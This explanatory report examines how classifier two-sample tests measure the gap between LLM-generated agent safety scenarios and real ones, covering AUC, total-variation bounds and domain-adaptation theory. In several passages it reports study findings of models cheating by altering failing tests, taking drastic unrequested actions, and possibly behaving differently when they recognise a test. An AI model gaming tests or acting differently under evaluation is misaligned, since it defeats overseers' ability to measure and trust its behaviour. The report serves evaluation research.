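# Using classifiers to measure how far generated agent scenarios differ from real ones

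## What it means to tell generated agent scenarios from real ones

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. It might search a mailbox, edit a file or run a program, then read the result and decide what to do next. Developers use large numbers of practice tasks to train agents to act safely and to test whether they do. Other language models now write many of these tasks. To check whether the generated tasks resemble the work people give to agents, researchers can train a classifier (a program that sorts examples into classes) to guess whether each task is generated or real, and count how often it is right. If its guesses are no better than chance, it has detected no difference. Near-perfect accuracy shows that the tasks differ in some way, but not whether the difference affects how an agent behaves.

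In this report, a scenario is one agent task with its setting. It has a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user writes), a set of tools, an environment the tools act on (such as a mailbox or a codebase), the user's messages, and a goal. A transcript is the record of an agent's run through a scenario, including every message, tool call and tool result. A generated scenario is one written wholly or mainly by a language model or a template program. A naturalistic scenario is one that people wrote for their own purposes or that comes from real use of a deployed agent.

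### How language models write scenarios in bulk

Records of real agents at work are scarce because, as *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out, they can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect at scale. Generating scenarios is cheaper. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for training agents in general tool use. From 100 popular domain names, a model generates descriptions of applications such as shops, travel sites and customer databases, of which 1,000 remain after filtering. For each description, the model writes ten user tasks, designs the database they need and fills it with sample records. It then writes tools that read and change the records, and code that checks whether an agent has completed each task. When code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the model for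 correction, up to five times. The pipeline produces 10,000 tasks at a cost of about $57 per 100 samples.

Safety scenarios also need a risk. Li and colleagues draw one from a taxonomy (a hidden instruction in a tool's description, for instance), have a planner lay out the task and where the risk enters, and then generate the user's request, the tool calls, the returned data and the agent's replies. They make a safe and an unsafe variant from the same plan. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) contains 1,072 test scenarios, 960 of them produced by automatic expansion. Two annotators reviewed 160 of those 960 for realism and other qualities. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source auditing tool, generates the scenario during the test, with one model playing the user and the tools while the model under test responds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 short written instructions and two auditor models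 to produce 362 transcripts for each model tested.

### One task in two versions

Take an email assistant whose user wants a file forwarded, and imagine two versions of the task.

In the generated scenario, the user writes two polite, complete sentences that name the file, Q3_Budget_Report.pdf, and give the recipient's full address. A search of the mailbox returns one message with that file attached. The message also has a second attachment, Salaries_CONFIDENTIAL.xlsx, and the recipient works for a competitor. In the human one, the user types "can you send marta the scan, the newer one". The address book holds three Martas. The search finds 240 hits but returns only 50, the scans have names like IMG_2204.pdf, and one tool call times out. The worst that could happen is a late insurance claim.

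A classifier could tell generated scenarios from real ones by the wording alone, or by how tidy the tool output is. The pipeline of Wang and colleagues shows how this tidiness can arise. Their model creates records so that every task is feasible, and adds a tool only when some task needs it. The user is assumed to be logged in already, so no task begins with an expired password. An average environment holds about 129 records in 18 or 19 tables, roughly seven to a table, so an agent has little clutter to search through. When a language model improvises the tool results instead, the faults are different. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that the unguided simulator sometimes defined "suspiciously convenient" tools, returned results that looked obviously fake, or failed to behave like a real user.

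Souly and colleagues separate differences in the task from differences in the environment, meaning the user's manner and the tool results. Better simulation can make the environment more realistic, but it can't do much about a task that rarely arises in ordinary use. For example, a test of whether an agent leaks secrets has to include a secret it could leak. A classifier may therefore separate generated scenarios from real ones perfectly by the high stakes of the task, even if every tool result looks authentic.

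### Three sets and three distances

Suppose a developer uses one model to generate 10,000 scenarios, trains an agent on 9,000 and tests it on the other 1,000. The test scenarios don't appear in training, but they can share the same patterns because the same model wrote them. If that model tends to put the word "confidential" on every dangerous file, the agent can learn to stop at the word, and it will then pass a test in which the same word marks every danger. That rule won't help the agent in a real mailbox where the damaging file is called notes2.docx.

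Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a similar effect in a neighbouring problem, the detection of malicious prompts. Fomin trained detectors on 18 datasets and scored them by AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 0.997 on new examples from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector could have learned signs of a prompt's origin instead of signs of attack. The study tested detectors, not agents, so the size of the gap may not carry over, though the mechanism plausibly does.

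Researchers sometimes guard against part of the problem. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents on one evaluator model's judgments and tested them with a different evaluator, so that the first evaluator's quirks could not inflate the result. This changed only the scoring, and the 72 test tasks still came from a random split.

Any claim about generated scenarios therefore involves three sets: the training pool, the test set, and a reference sample of naturalistic scenarios. The distance between two sets can differ from pair to pair. Souly and colleagues built their reference sample from their institute's logged sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

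| Pair | What the distance bears on | How it can be small while the other two are large |
|---|---|---|
| Training pool and test set | How much the test asks beyond what training covered | One generator writes both, and neither resembles real use |
| Test set and naturalistic scenarios | Whether test scores are a guide to behaviour in use | Developers take the test from logs and train on generated tasks |
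| Training pool and naturalistic scenarios | How far the training has to stretch in use | Developers train on logged tasks and test on contrived emergencies |

If the training pool and the test set have nearly the same distribution, they must differ from the naturalistic scenarios by nearly the same amount, but that amount can be anything from zero to the maximum. A developer who reports that no classifier can tell the pool from the test set has therefore shown that the test set fairly samples the training distribution, but not how similar either is to deployment scenarios.

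### The basic recipe

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps, which apply to scenarios as they stand:

1. Collect examples from both sources in equal numbers and label each by its source, say 0 for naturalistic and 1 for generated.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that an example carries the label 1.
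4. Score the classifier on the held-out part.
5. Compare the score with what guessing would give.

Testing on held-out examples is essential, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and separate even two identical sources perfectly on that data. Variants of one seed belong on the same side of the split, or the classifier may recognise a task from training. File formats and headers also have to match between the generated and real scenarios.

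A language model can replace the trained classifier, so the third step is unnecessary. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a model two transcripts, tell it that one comes from a synthetic test and the other from a real user, and ask it to rank them by realism. Their realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the synthetic transcript as more realistic. Prompts can overfit, as trained classifiers can, so Souly and colleagues tuned theirs on a separate development subset.

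### AUC and the level of chance

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that the classifier gives a random example of one class a higher score than a random example of the other.

Suppose the held-out part contains four generated and four human scenarios. The classifier scores the generated ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the human ones 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. AUC is the share of the 16 possible generated-human pairs in which the generated scenario scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The 0.9 and the 0.8 are each higher than all four human scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier misclassifies the generated scenario at 0.4 and the human one at 0.7, so its accuracy is six out of eight, or 75%.

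Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the mix of classes, but the accuracy of guessing depends on the mix. Given 900 generated scenarios and 100 human ones, a classifier that always answers "generated" has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.5. *AUC optimization and the two-sample problem* starts from the observation that if both sets come from the same distribution, even the best possible scoring rule has an AUC of exactly 0.5. An AUC far below 0.5 on a decent number of examples means that the classifier, usually a prompted language model, can tell the sets apart but has the labels backwards.

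A classifier's accuracy on a small held-out set can differ from 50% by chance. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab, if the two sources are identical and equally large, accuracy on n held-out examples is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). With 100 examples, the standard deviation is five percentage points, so an accuracy of 58% could still be luck. With 10,000, it is half a point, and 58% is too high to be luck.

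### Where the method comes from

The underlying question is whether two samples come from the same distribution, which statisticians call the two-sample problem. Classical tests work well for single measurements but lose power quickly when each observation has many attributes. Friedman's 2003 conference paper, *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, proposed training a classifier on the pooled samples and applying an ordinary one-dimensional test to its scores. Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit Friedman with the idea, and their phrase "classifier two-sample test" is the usual name for it in machine learning.

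Data-science competitions came to use the same method for a practical reason. Contestants train on one dataset and are ranked on another, and when the two differ, their own checks mislead them. *Adversarial Validation, Explained* (Zając, 2016) proposes a classifier that distinguishes training from test examples, so that contestants can check their models on the training examples most like the test set. In FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one*, three classifiers score AUCs between 0.498 and 0.501 on data from a Santander bank competition on customer satisfaction, which means they detect no difference between the two sets. FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two* reports an AUC of 0.87 on financial data from the Numerai tournament.

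In *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (2020), Pan, Pham and colleagues trace the word "adversarial" in "adversarial validation" to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network imitates real data and a second tries to spot the imitations. The name is slightly misleading because those two networks train against each other, while adversarial validation uses a single classifier that nothing tries to deceive, as Qian, Wang and colleagues note in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). Pan and colleagues, writing at Uber, knew of no earlier published study of the method, though it was popular in competitions. In 2025, researchers who audit AI agents began to replace the classifier with language models, which need no training examples and can explain their choices in words.

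### Detecting a difference, measuring it, and knowing whether it matters

Detection is the easiest of the three and the least informative. Friedman warned that such tests will "nearly always reject given enough data", since two distributions are rarely exactly equal in practice. The 58% result on 10,000 examples shows a difference that is certain but small.

Measuring how well generated scenarios can be separated from real ones depends on the size of the score and the classifier that produced it. Separability is how well the best available provenance classifier (one that predicts source) does on examples it has not seen, so a weak classifier understates it. The score also has a maximum. If every generated scenario has curly quotation marks and no human-written one does, the AUC is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the tasks, tools and users had nothing in common either. Formulas that convert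 accuracy into a distance have both limits.

Neither number measures whether the agent would act differently. Kissane and colleagues gave the simulator real system prompts, tools and codebases to work from, which made its coding audits considerably harder to tell from real sessions. The judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" far less often. But there was no significant change in how often the main model they tested cheated by altering a failing test when told to fix the code. They call this result preliminary and say a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain it is being tested.

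Anthropic's revision of Petri made the scenarios more realistic, partly by placing the temptations later in the conversation and among mundane material. Most measures of misconduct stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed or ignored the temptation. If so, the added realism lowered that score by making the scenarios less likely to provoke such actions.

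## What classifier accuracy says about the distance between two sets

A classifier's accuracy on generated and real scenarios gives a minimum for one particular distance between the two sets, the total variation distance (TV). To define it, take any property that a scenario either has or lacks, such as "the user's message contains a typo" or "the mailbox holds more than 200 messages". Statisticians call such a property an event. For each event, compare the share of generated scenarios that have it with the share of real scenarios that do. TV is the largest gap that any event produces. If P is the distribution of generated scenarios and Q the distribution of real ones, then

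TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events E, of |P(E) − Q(E)|

As an example, suppose that scenarios differ only in how the user phrases the request, with these shares:

| Phrasing of the request | Generated (P) | Real (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 70% | 20% |
| Short command | 20% | 30% |
| Fragment | 10% | 50% |

The event "full sentences" has a gap of 50 points, and no event or combination of events has a larger one, so TV is 0.5. Half the sum of the row-by-row differences, (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4)/2, is also 0.5.

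TV is one of many ways to measure how alike two datasets are. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 of them and puts those that use a classifier in one of ten categories. TV is useful for safety because it limits how much an agent's rate of unsafe actions can differ between two sets.

### From accuracy to a minimum distance

Suppose that half the test examples are generated and half are real. A classifier that answers "generated" whenever a scenario has property E is right on a share P(E) of the generated scenarios and a share 1 − Q(E) of the real ones. Its accuracy is the average of the two, which is 1/2 + [P(E) − Q(E)]/2. The best possible classifier uses the event with the largest gap, so

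best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

In the example this is 75%. Any other classifier does no better, so a classifier whose true accuracy is a shows that

TV ≥ 2a − 1

An accuracy of 90% therefore means a TV of at least 0.8. In the example, a classifier that answers "real" only for fragments is right on 90% of the generated scenarios and 50% of the real ones. Its accuracy is 70%, which means a TV of at least 0.4, and the true TV is 0.5. A worse classifier would give a lower minimum. Accuracy alone never gives a maximum, because a better classifier might exist.

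The formula uses the true accuracy, but a held-out set only gives an estimate. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out examples right, the standard error is about one percentage point and the lower 95% confidence limit on its accuracy is 88.4%. The lower bound on TV is then 0.77 instead of 0.80. When the classes differ in size, the accuracy in the formula should be the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

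### The same calculation for AUC

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a bound on the AUC of any detector of AI-written text, and the bound holds for any two distributions. For a classifier that scores each scenario, with higher scores meaning "more likely generated", AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every score cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of generated scenarios that score above the cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of real ones that do.

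"The score is above the cut-off" is an event, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The curve therefore never rises more than TV above the diagonal, and it never goes above 1. The part of the unit square that it cannot reach is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, whose area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

and solving for TV gives

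TV ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2·AUC)

An AUC of 0.8 means a total variation distance of at least 0.37, and an AUC of 0.9 means at least 0.55. These minimums are lower than those for accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9. No formula that uses only the AUC can raise them, because Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any distribution of human text, there is a distribution of AI text and a detector for which the distance exactly equals the minimum.

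In the phrasing example, the best score ranks full sentences as most likely to be generated and fragments as least likely, which gives an AUC of 0.785. From that AUC, the formula gives a minimum distance of 0.34, while the accuracy at the best cut-off gives the true value of 0.5. Both are worth reporting, as long as the researcher picks the cut-off on examples outside the held-out set, because a cut-off chosen on the held-out set would look better than it is.

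*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) proves a bound in the other direction: the best possible AUC is at least 1/2 + TV/2. If 0.785 were the best possible AUC, TV would lie between 0.34 and 0.57. A trained classifier may fall short of the best possible AUC, so an observed 0.785 shows only that TV is at least 0.34.

### Choosing between two transcripts

Kissane and colleagues gave their judge pairs of transcripts, one real and one generated, instead of single transcripts. If the judge assigns each transcript a fixed score and picks the higher-scoring one as generated, its accuracy on random pairs equals the AUC of that score, which is the probability that a generated transcript outscores a real one. A realism win rate of 20% means the judge was right on 80% of pairs, which then implies an AUC of 0.8 and a total variation distance of at least 0.37.

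The accuracy formula would give 0.6, which may be too high. In the phrasing example, the best judge is right on 78.5% of pairs, so the formula gives 2 × 0.785 − 1 = 0.57, but the true distance is 0.5.

A prompted language model that sees both transcripts at once may not give each one a fixed score. It might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, or favour whichever comes first. Its accuracy is then not the AUC of any score, but the lower bound on TV still holds. Given transcripts x and y in random order, the best guess about which is generated comes from comparing P(x)Q(y) with P(y)Q(x), which is the same as comparing P(x)/Q(x) with P(y)/Q(y). The best possible judge therefore does use a fixed score, and no judge can be right more often than that score's AUC. This argument assumes random pairing. If a researcher pairs each generated transcript with a real one from the same codebase, the result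 excludes differences between codebases.

### The classifier two-sample test

At the usual 5% significance level, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test rejects the hypothesis that the two sets come from the same distribution when the classifier's accuracy on n held-out examples is more than 1.645 standard errors above one half. The threshold is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n, or 52.6% for 1,000 examples.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power at the 5% level is

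power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and 0.82 is half of 1.645. With a true accuracy of 55%, the power is 94% for 1,000 held-out examples but only 26% for 100. Solving for n gives the number of examples that a researcher needs for 80% power:

| True accuracy | Minimum TV | Held-out examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | about 150 |
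| 55% | 0.10 | about 620 |
| 52% | 0.04 | about 3,900 |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | about 62,000 |

Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it. Half of them have to be real scenarios, which are scarcer than generated ones. Each real scenario can go either to training, where it may improve the classifier, or to the held-out part, where it reduces the standard error. In the trade-off Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe, a simple classifier needs little training data but misses complicated patterns, while a flexible one finds them but leaves fewer examples for the test. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the held-out part. This uses every example, but the five results are not independent, so the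 simple standard error is only approximate.

A classifier needs few examples to detect large differences in topic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning conference papers from different subject categories, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, and their neural-network test had a power of 1.00 with 138 to 394 held-out papers. When both samples were Bayesian papers, the test raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

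*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if two distributions differ at all, the distance between collections of n independent samples from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This is compatible with Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, which concerns single texts, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results. Sadasivan and colleagues object that the samples must be independent, while sentences in one document are often correlated. The same objection applies to a transcript of fifty tool calls, which is closer to one sample than to fifty.

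### When a score of 0.5 is wrong

An accuracy near 50% can mean that the two sets are alike or that the classifier is poor. In an example from Bischoff and colleagues, the classifier compares a dataset with a Gaussian distribution fitted to it. The two differ, but the accuracy is 50% if the classifier has too few samples or if the researcher chooses the neural network badly.

Making the classifier more flexible does not always help it detect a difference. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, drew 50 points from a mixture of two bell curves and tested them against a standard bell curve. With only single bell curves as alternatives, the test missed the difference (p = 0.68). With two-curve mixtures, p fell to 0.05. With fifteen-curve mixtures, the test again missed the difference, because such a mixture can fit the random bumps of any sample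 of 50.

A method developed to look for new physics in particle-collider data replaces accuracy with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit the reference distribution with how well they fit a learned deformation of it. The method trains and evaluates on the same data, and corrects for overfitting by checking what ratio it would get from data that do follow the reference. In benchmarks run by the method's developers, it was generally more sensitive to small departures than the accuracy-based test. It also suits a large reference set and a small set of observations. Generated scenarios usually outnumber real ones, so they can serve as the reference set.

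Bansal and colleagues keep the classifier but change how the test uses its scores. Standard accuracy applies a cut-off at 0.5, so a classifier that ranks scenarios well but scores them all above 0.5 has an accuracy of exactly 50%. Their conformal test uses only the ranking. It ranks the score of one example from the second set among the scores of m examples from the first. If the two sets have the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. The test repeats this for many examples and checks whether the ranks spread evenly. If each repeat uses fresh comparison examples, the false-alarm rate is exact for any sample size and any classifier.

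In a test on simulated images of distant galaxies, researchers deliberately biased one sampler, then degraded the classifier by mixing its parameters with random ones. With 80% random parameters, the standard test detected the bias in 40% of trials, and two versions of the conformal test detected it in 74% and 86%. With 95% random parameters, all three detected it in 16% of trials or fewer. The conformal test therefore compensates for a badly placed cut-off or a noisy ranking, but it can't find a difference that the ranking doesn't reflect.

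The version with fresh comparison examples needs m of them for each scenario it tests, so testing 500 real scenarios with m = 50 takes 25,000 generated ones. Another version reuses a single comparison set, but its false-alarm rate is only approximately right in finite samples. In both versions, the average rank divided by m is close to 1 − AUC or to AUC, depending on which class the classifier scores higher, so the AUC formula converts it into a lower bound on TV.

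### Reading a density ratio off the classifier

A classifier that estimates probabilities also shows which scenarios are over-represented in one of the sets. Suppose it has equal numbers of both classes and gives scenario x a probability c of being generated. By Bayes' rule, the correct value is c = P(x)/[P(x) + Q(x)], so 1 − c = Q(x)/[P(x) + Q(x)]. Dividing the first by the second gives

P(x)/Q(x) = c/(1 − c)

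The quantity c/(1 − c) is the density ratio, or how many times as likely the scenario is in the generated set as in the real one. In the phrasing example, a full-sentence request has c = 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and a ratio of 3.5. A fragment has c = 0.17 and a ratio of 0.2, so it is five times as common in real use as in the generated set. If the training data have ten generated scenarios for each real one, c/(1 − c) is ten times too high, and the researcher has to divide it by ten.

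The ratio c/(1 − c) is very sensitive to errors when c is near 0 or 1. A c of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and a c of 0.999 gives 999, but few classifiers are accurate to the third decimal place. The ranking is more robust than the values because the ratio always rises with c. Researchers also use these ratios as weights, for instance to make a safety score better reflect the mix of scenarios in real use.

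### The domain-adaptation bound

The results so far concern only the two sets. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) study what happens when a system trained on one set is used on the other. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user. They call the training distribution the source and the new distribution the target. For an agent, the source could be the training pool and the target could be deployment, with a rule that decides "proceed" or "stop" for each scenario.

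They don't use TV, for two reasons. Researchers cannot estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also too strict, because it counts every possible event, including events that have nothing to do with the system's mistakes. They use a distance that counts only events that some classifier in a chosen family H can pick out. To measure it, a researcher finds the classifier in H that best separates source from target examples. If this classifier has error rate e, the distance is

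d = 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier error e of 10% gives an A-distance of 1.6, on a scale from 0 to 2. Since accuracy is 1 − e, the A-distance is exactly twice the minimum total variation distance (TV) implied by that accuracy. Finding the best classifier in most families is computationally intractable, so researchers use the error of the classifier they trained and usually call the result the proxy A-distance.

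Their main theorem bounds the error of any rule h on the target. Leaving aside sampling error,

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family achieves. If the source error is 2%, the distance is 0.1 and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 10%, because the bound adds only half the distance.

The proof compares h with this best joint rule:

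1. On the target, h can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
2. The rate at which they disagree can rise by at most d/2 between source and target.
3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding the terms gives the bound. The second step requires the theorem's distance to cover events where two rules in the family disagree. A provenance classifier from the same family may not cover these events, so the proxy A-distance is a stand-in for the theorem's distance.

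Sampling error also matters. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each set, 95% confidence and a very simple family of classifiers (one with a VC dimension of 10, which means that it can label at most ten points in every possible way), the sampling term is about 0.57. For large neural networks it exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but a developer can't put an agent's numbers into it and get a guarantee. Experiments have to test whether the measured distance predicts lost performance in practice.

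### Why a change in the right answer is invisible

A developer can estimate the first two terms in the bound from labelled source examples and unlabelled examples from both sets. Estimating the joint error λ requires target labels, which are missing in the setting the theorem describes. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) says that researchers usually assume λ is small, and warns against ignoring it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that reducing the distance between the samples can be insufficient when no single rule does well on both.

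Suppose an office agent's training pool and its deployment contain exactly the same scenarios. In 30% of them, a user asks the agent to send staff salaries to an outside address. The developer's graders always mark sending the salaries as wrong. At the deploying company, the address belongs to the payroll contractor, so sending them is right, but nothing in the scenario mentions the contract. An agent that follows its training perfectly has an error rate of 0% in the pool and 30% in deployment.

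Because the scenarios are identical, the best provenance classifier has an AUC of 0.5 and the proxy A-distance is 0. The 30% falls entirely in λ, because any rule that handles the salary requests correctly in one place gets them wrong in the other. This is concept shift, a change in the correct answer for the same input. A better classifier or a larger sample would not help, and a developer would need correct answers from deployment, which could be added to the classifier's input along with the scenario.

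Trying to make generated scenarios harder to spot can also change λ, the joint error. The paper on domain-adversarial networks describes this effect in training methods that change the data's representation until a classifier cannot separate source from target. Something similar could happen when a developer rewrites generated scenarios until a classifier fails. The rewriting might remove the detail that made an action dangerous, while the developer keeps the old label.

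### A minimum where safety needs a maximum

Now suppose there is no concept shift, so that an agent behaves in the same way, and graders judge it in the same way, whenever the same scenario comes up. Let u(x) be the probability that the agent acts unsafely in scenario x. Since u(x) is between 0 and 1, its average over the two sets cannot differ by more than TV:

|unsafe rate in deployment − unsafe rate in the test set| ≤ TV

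If TV is 0.04 and the agent acts unsafely in 0.1% of test scenarios, it acts unsafely in at most 4.1% of deployment scenarios. A developer would want this guarantee, but it requires an upper bound on TV, and a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound. If a provenance classifier is 52% accurate, TV is at least 0.04 but could be 0.9, so accuracy near chance never certifies that an agent is safe.

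The guarantee would be weak for rare harms even if the developer knew TV exactly. In the example, a TV of 0.04 allows the unsafe rate to be 41 times as high in deployment as in testing. Ruling out a doubling would require a TV of 0.001 or less. But the cap is often far too loose. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the corresponding bound on a classifier's error over-pessimistic, because it assumes that the errors could fall on any set of inputs. An agent's unsafe actions probably follow some pattern, and most of the events that separate generated from real scenarios are unrelated to it.

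More data would not turn this lower bound on TV into an upper bound without further assumptions. For example, if a trillion possible scenarios are split at random into two halves and each source draws from a different half, TV is 1. But 10,000 samples from each source would almost certainly contain no repeats, and if the split follows no pattern, no classifier could do better than chance on new examples. The samples would look the same as if both sources drew from the whole trillion.

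Sadasivan and colleagues faced this difficulty when they tried to show that larger language models produce text closer to human text. They divided the model's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word or word fragment with its group, and compared how often short sequences of groups occurred in web text and in the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The estimated distance was smaller for larger models. But merging words into groups can hide differences, not create them, so apart from sampling error this estimate is also a minimum.

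### Two worked cases

In the first case, every generated scenario contains a formatting token that real ones lack, such as a stray marker after each tool result. A classifier that looks for the marker separates the two sets perfectly, so TV is 1 and the proxy A-distance is 2, the maximum for each. Suppose the agent ignores the marker, the scenarios are otherwise alike, and the agent acts unsafely in 2% of each set. A TV of 1 allows the two rates to differ by up to 100 percentage points, but here they are the same.

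The developer can delete the marker and train a new classifier. If its accuracy is 55%, the lower bound on TV falls from 1 to 0.1, though the agent behaves as before. To find out whether the agent ignores the marker, the developer can run the same scenarios with and without it. An agent trained on the generated pool might have learned to associate the marker with danger or treat it as a sign of a test.

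In the second case, 99% of deployment scenarios are just like those in the generated pool. The other 1% are of a kind the pool lacks, and the agent acts unsafely in all of them and nowhere else. Its unsafe rate is 0% in the pool and 1% in deployment, or 10,000 unsafe actions per million tasks.

Here TV is 0.01, because the two sets differ most in how often the missing kind occurs, which is 1% of the time in real scenarios and never in generated ones. The best classifier labels the missing kind "real" and everything else "generated". It is right on all the generated scenarios and 1% of the real ones, so its accuracy is 50.5%. By the power formula, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs 62,000 held-out examples, half of them real. With 1,000 examples, the test would most likely fail to detect the difference, and the developer might conclude that the pool matches deployment.

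Accuracy is an inefficient statistic here because it averages the missing kind with the 99% of real scenarios that no classifier can tell from generated ones. Counting only the scenarios that look nothing like the pool (those with a density ratio close to zero) works much better. Suppose a classifier already recognises the missing kind without error. Among 670 real held-out scenarios, it flags at least five about 80% of the time, and among 670 generated ones it flags none. If the two sets had the same distribution, each flag would be equally likely to come from either set, so the chance of all five coming from the real one would be 1 in 32. About 1,340 examples are therefore enough to detect the difference, compared with 62,000 when using accuracy.

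That figure assumes the classifier has already learned to recognise the missing kind, which it must do from the real scenarios in its training set. If that set has 2,000 real scenarios, about 20 are of the missing kind. If the developer has only 200 real scenarios in all, there is a 13% chance that none are, and then no classifier trained on them can learn to recognise it.

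## Whether separability predicts lost performance in experiments with known shifts

The domain-adaptation bound gives an upper limit on a system's error on new data, but it does not show whether a larger distance goes with a larger loss in practice. Researchers have tested this on ordinary classifiers, such as programs that recognise digits or sort reviews into positive and negative, where they can choose the shift, label the new data and count the extra mistakes. This is much harder with an agent. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use models that are small by current standards, so they are only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

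In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, an early example from computer vision, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of 12 collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Object recognisers trained on one collection also tended to do worse on the others.

### Which shifts a detector finds

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared shift detectors on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). It altered only the test images, in ten ways that included adding noise, rotating the pictures and removing part of one class. Some alterations affected every image and others only 10% or 50% of them.

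One of the detectors was a classifier two-sample test that used a neural network and held out half of the images. The best detector overall ran the digit or object classifier already in use on both sets and compared the probabilities it gave each class, without trying to tell which set an image came from. The table shows the share of shifts each one detected.

| Test images available | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
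|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Outputs of the task model | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The provenance classifier has to learn from scratch what separates the two sets, and uses half of its data to do so, whereas the task model had already learned from tens of thousands of labelled images.

Some shifts were much harder to detect than others. With 100 images, the better detector detected strong noise 63% of the time and slight noise 3% of the time. With 10,000 images, it detected strong noise every time and slight noise only 10% of the time. Shifts that affected a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, with rates of 25% at 100 images and 66% at 10,000.

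Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. They created the first by splitting COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, so that the training images showed angles from 0° to 175° and the test images showed the rest. The detectors flagged a clear difference, but the object classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The second shift was unintended. The official training and test sets of MNIST are supposed to come from a random split, but the detectors flagged a difference there too. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The shift made no practical difference to digit recognition.

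### Predicting the drop from the distance

Researchers can try to predict how much accuracy a model will lose by learning the relation between distance and loss from past cases. Elsahar and Gallé (2019) did this for sentiment analysis in *To Annotate or Not?*, using reviews from 23 domains: 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB. They trained a model on each domain and tested it on the other 22, which gave 506 shifts. For each shift, they also trained a provenance classifier on the unlabelled text and computed the proxy A-distance. To predict the drop on a new domain, they fitted a straight line relating distance to the drops measured on other, labelled domains, and read off the value at the new domain's distance.

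Always guessing the average drop gave a mean error of 5.2 percentage points. Predicting the drop from the proxy A-distance reduced the mean error to 2.5 points. Training the provenance classifier on the task model's internal representation of the text, instead of the text itself, reduced it to 2.2 points and cut the worst error from 8.2 points to 4.6. Elsahar and Gallé judged the predictions acceptable after training on as few as three labelled domains.

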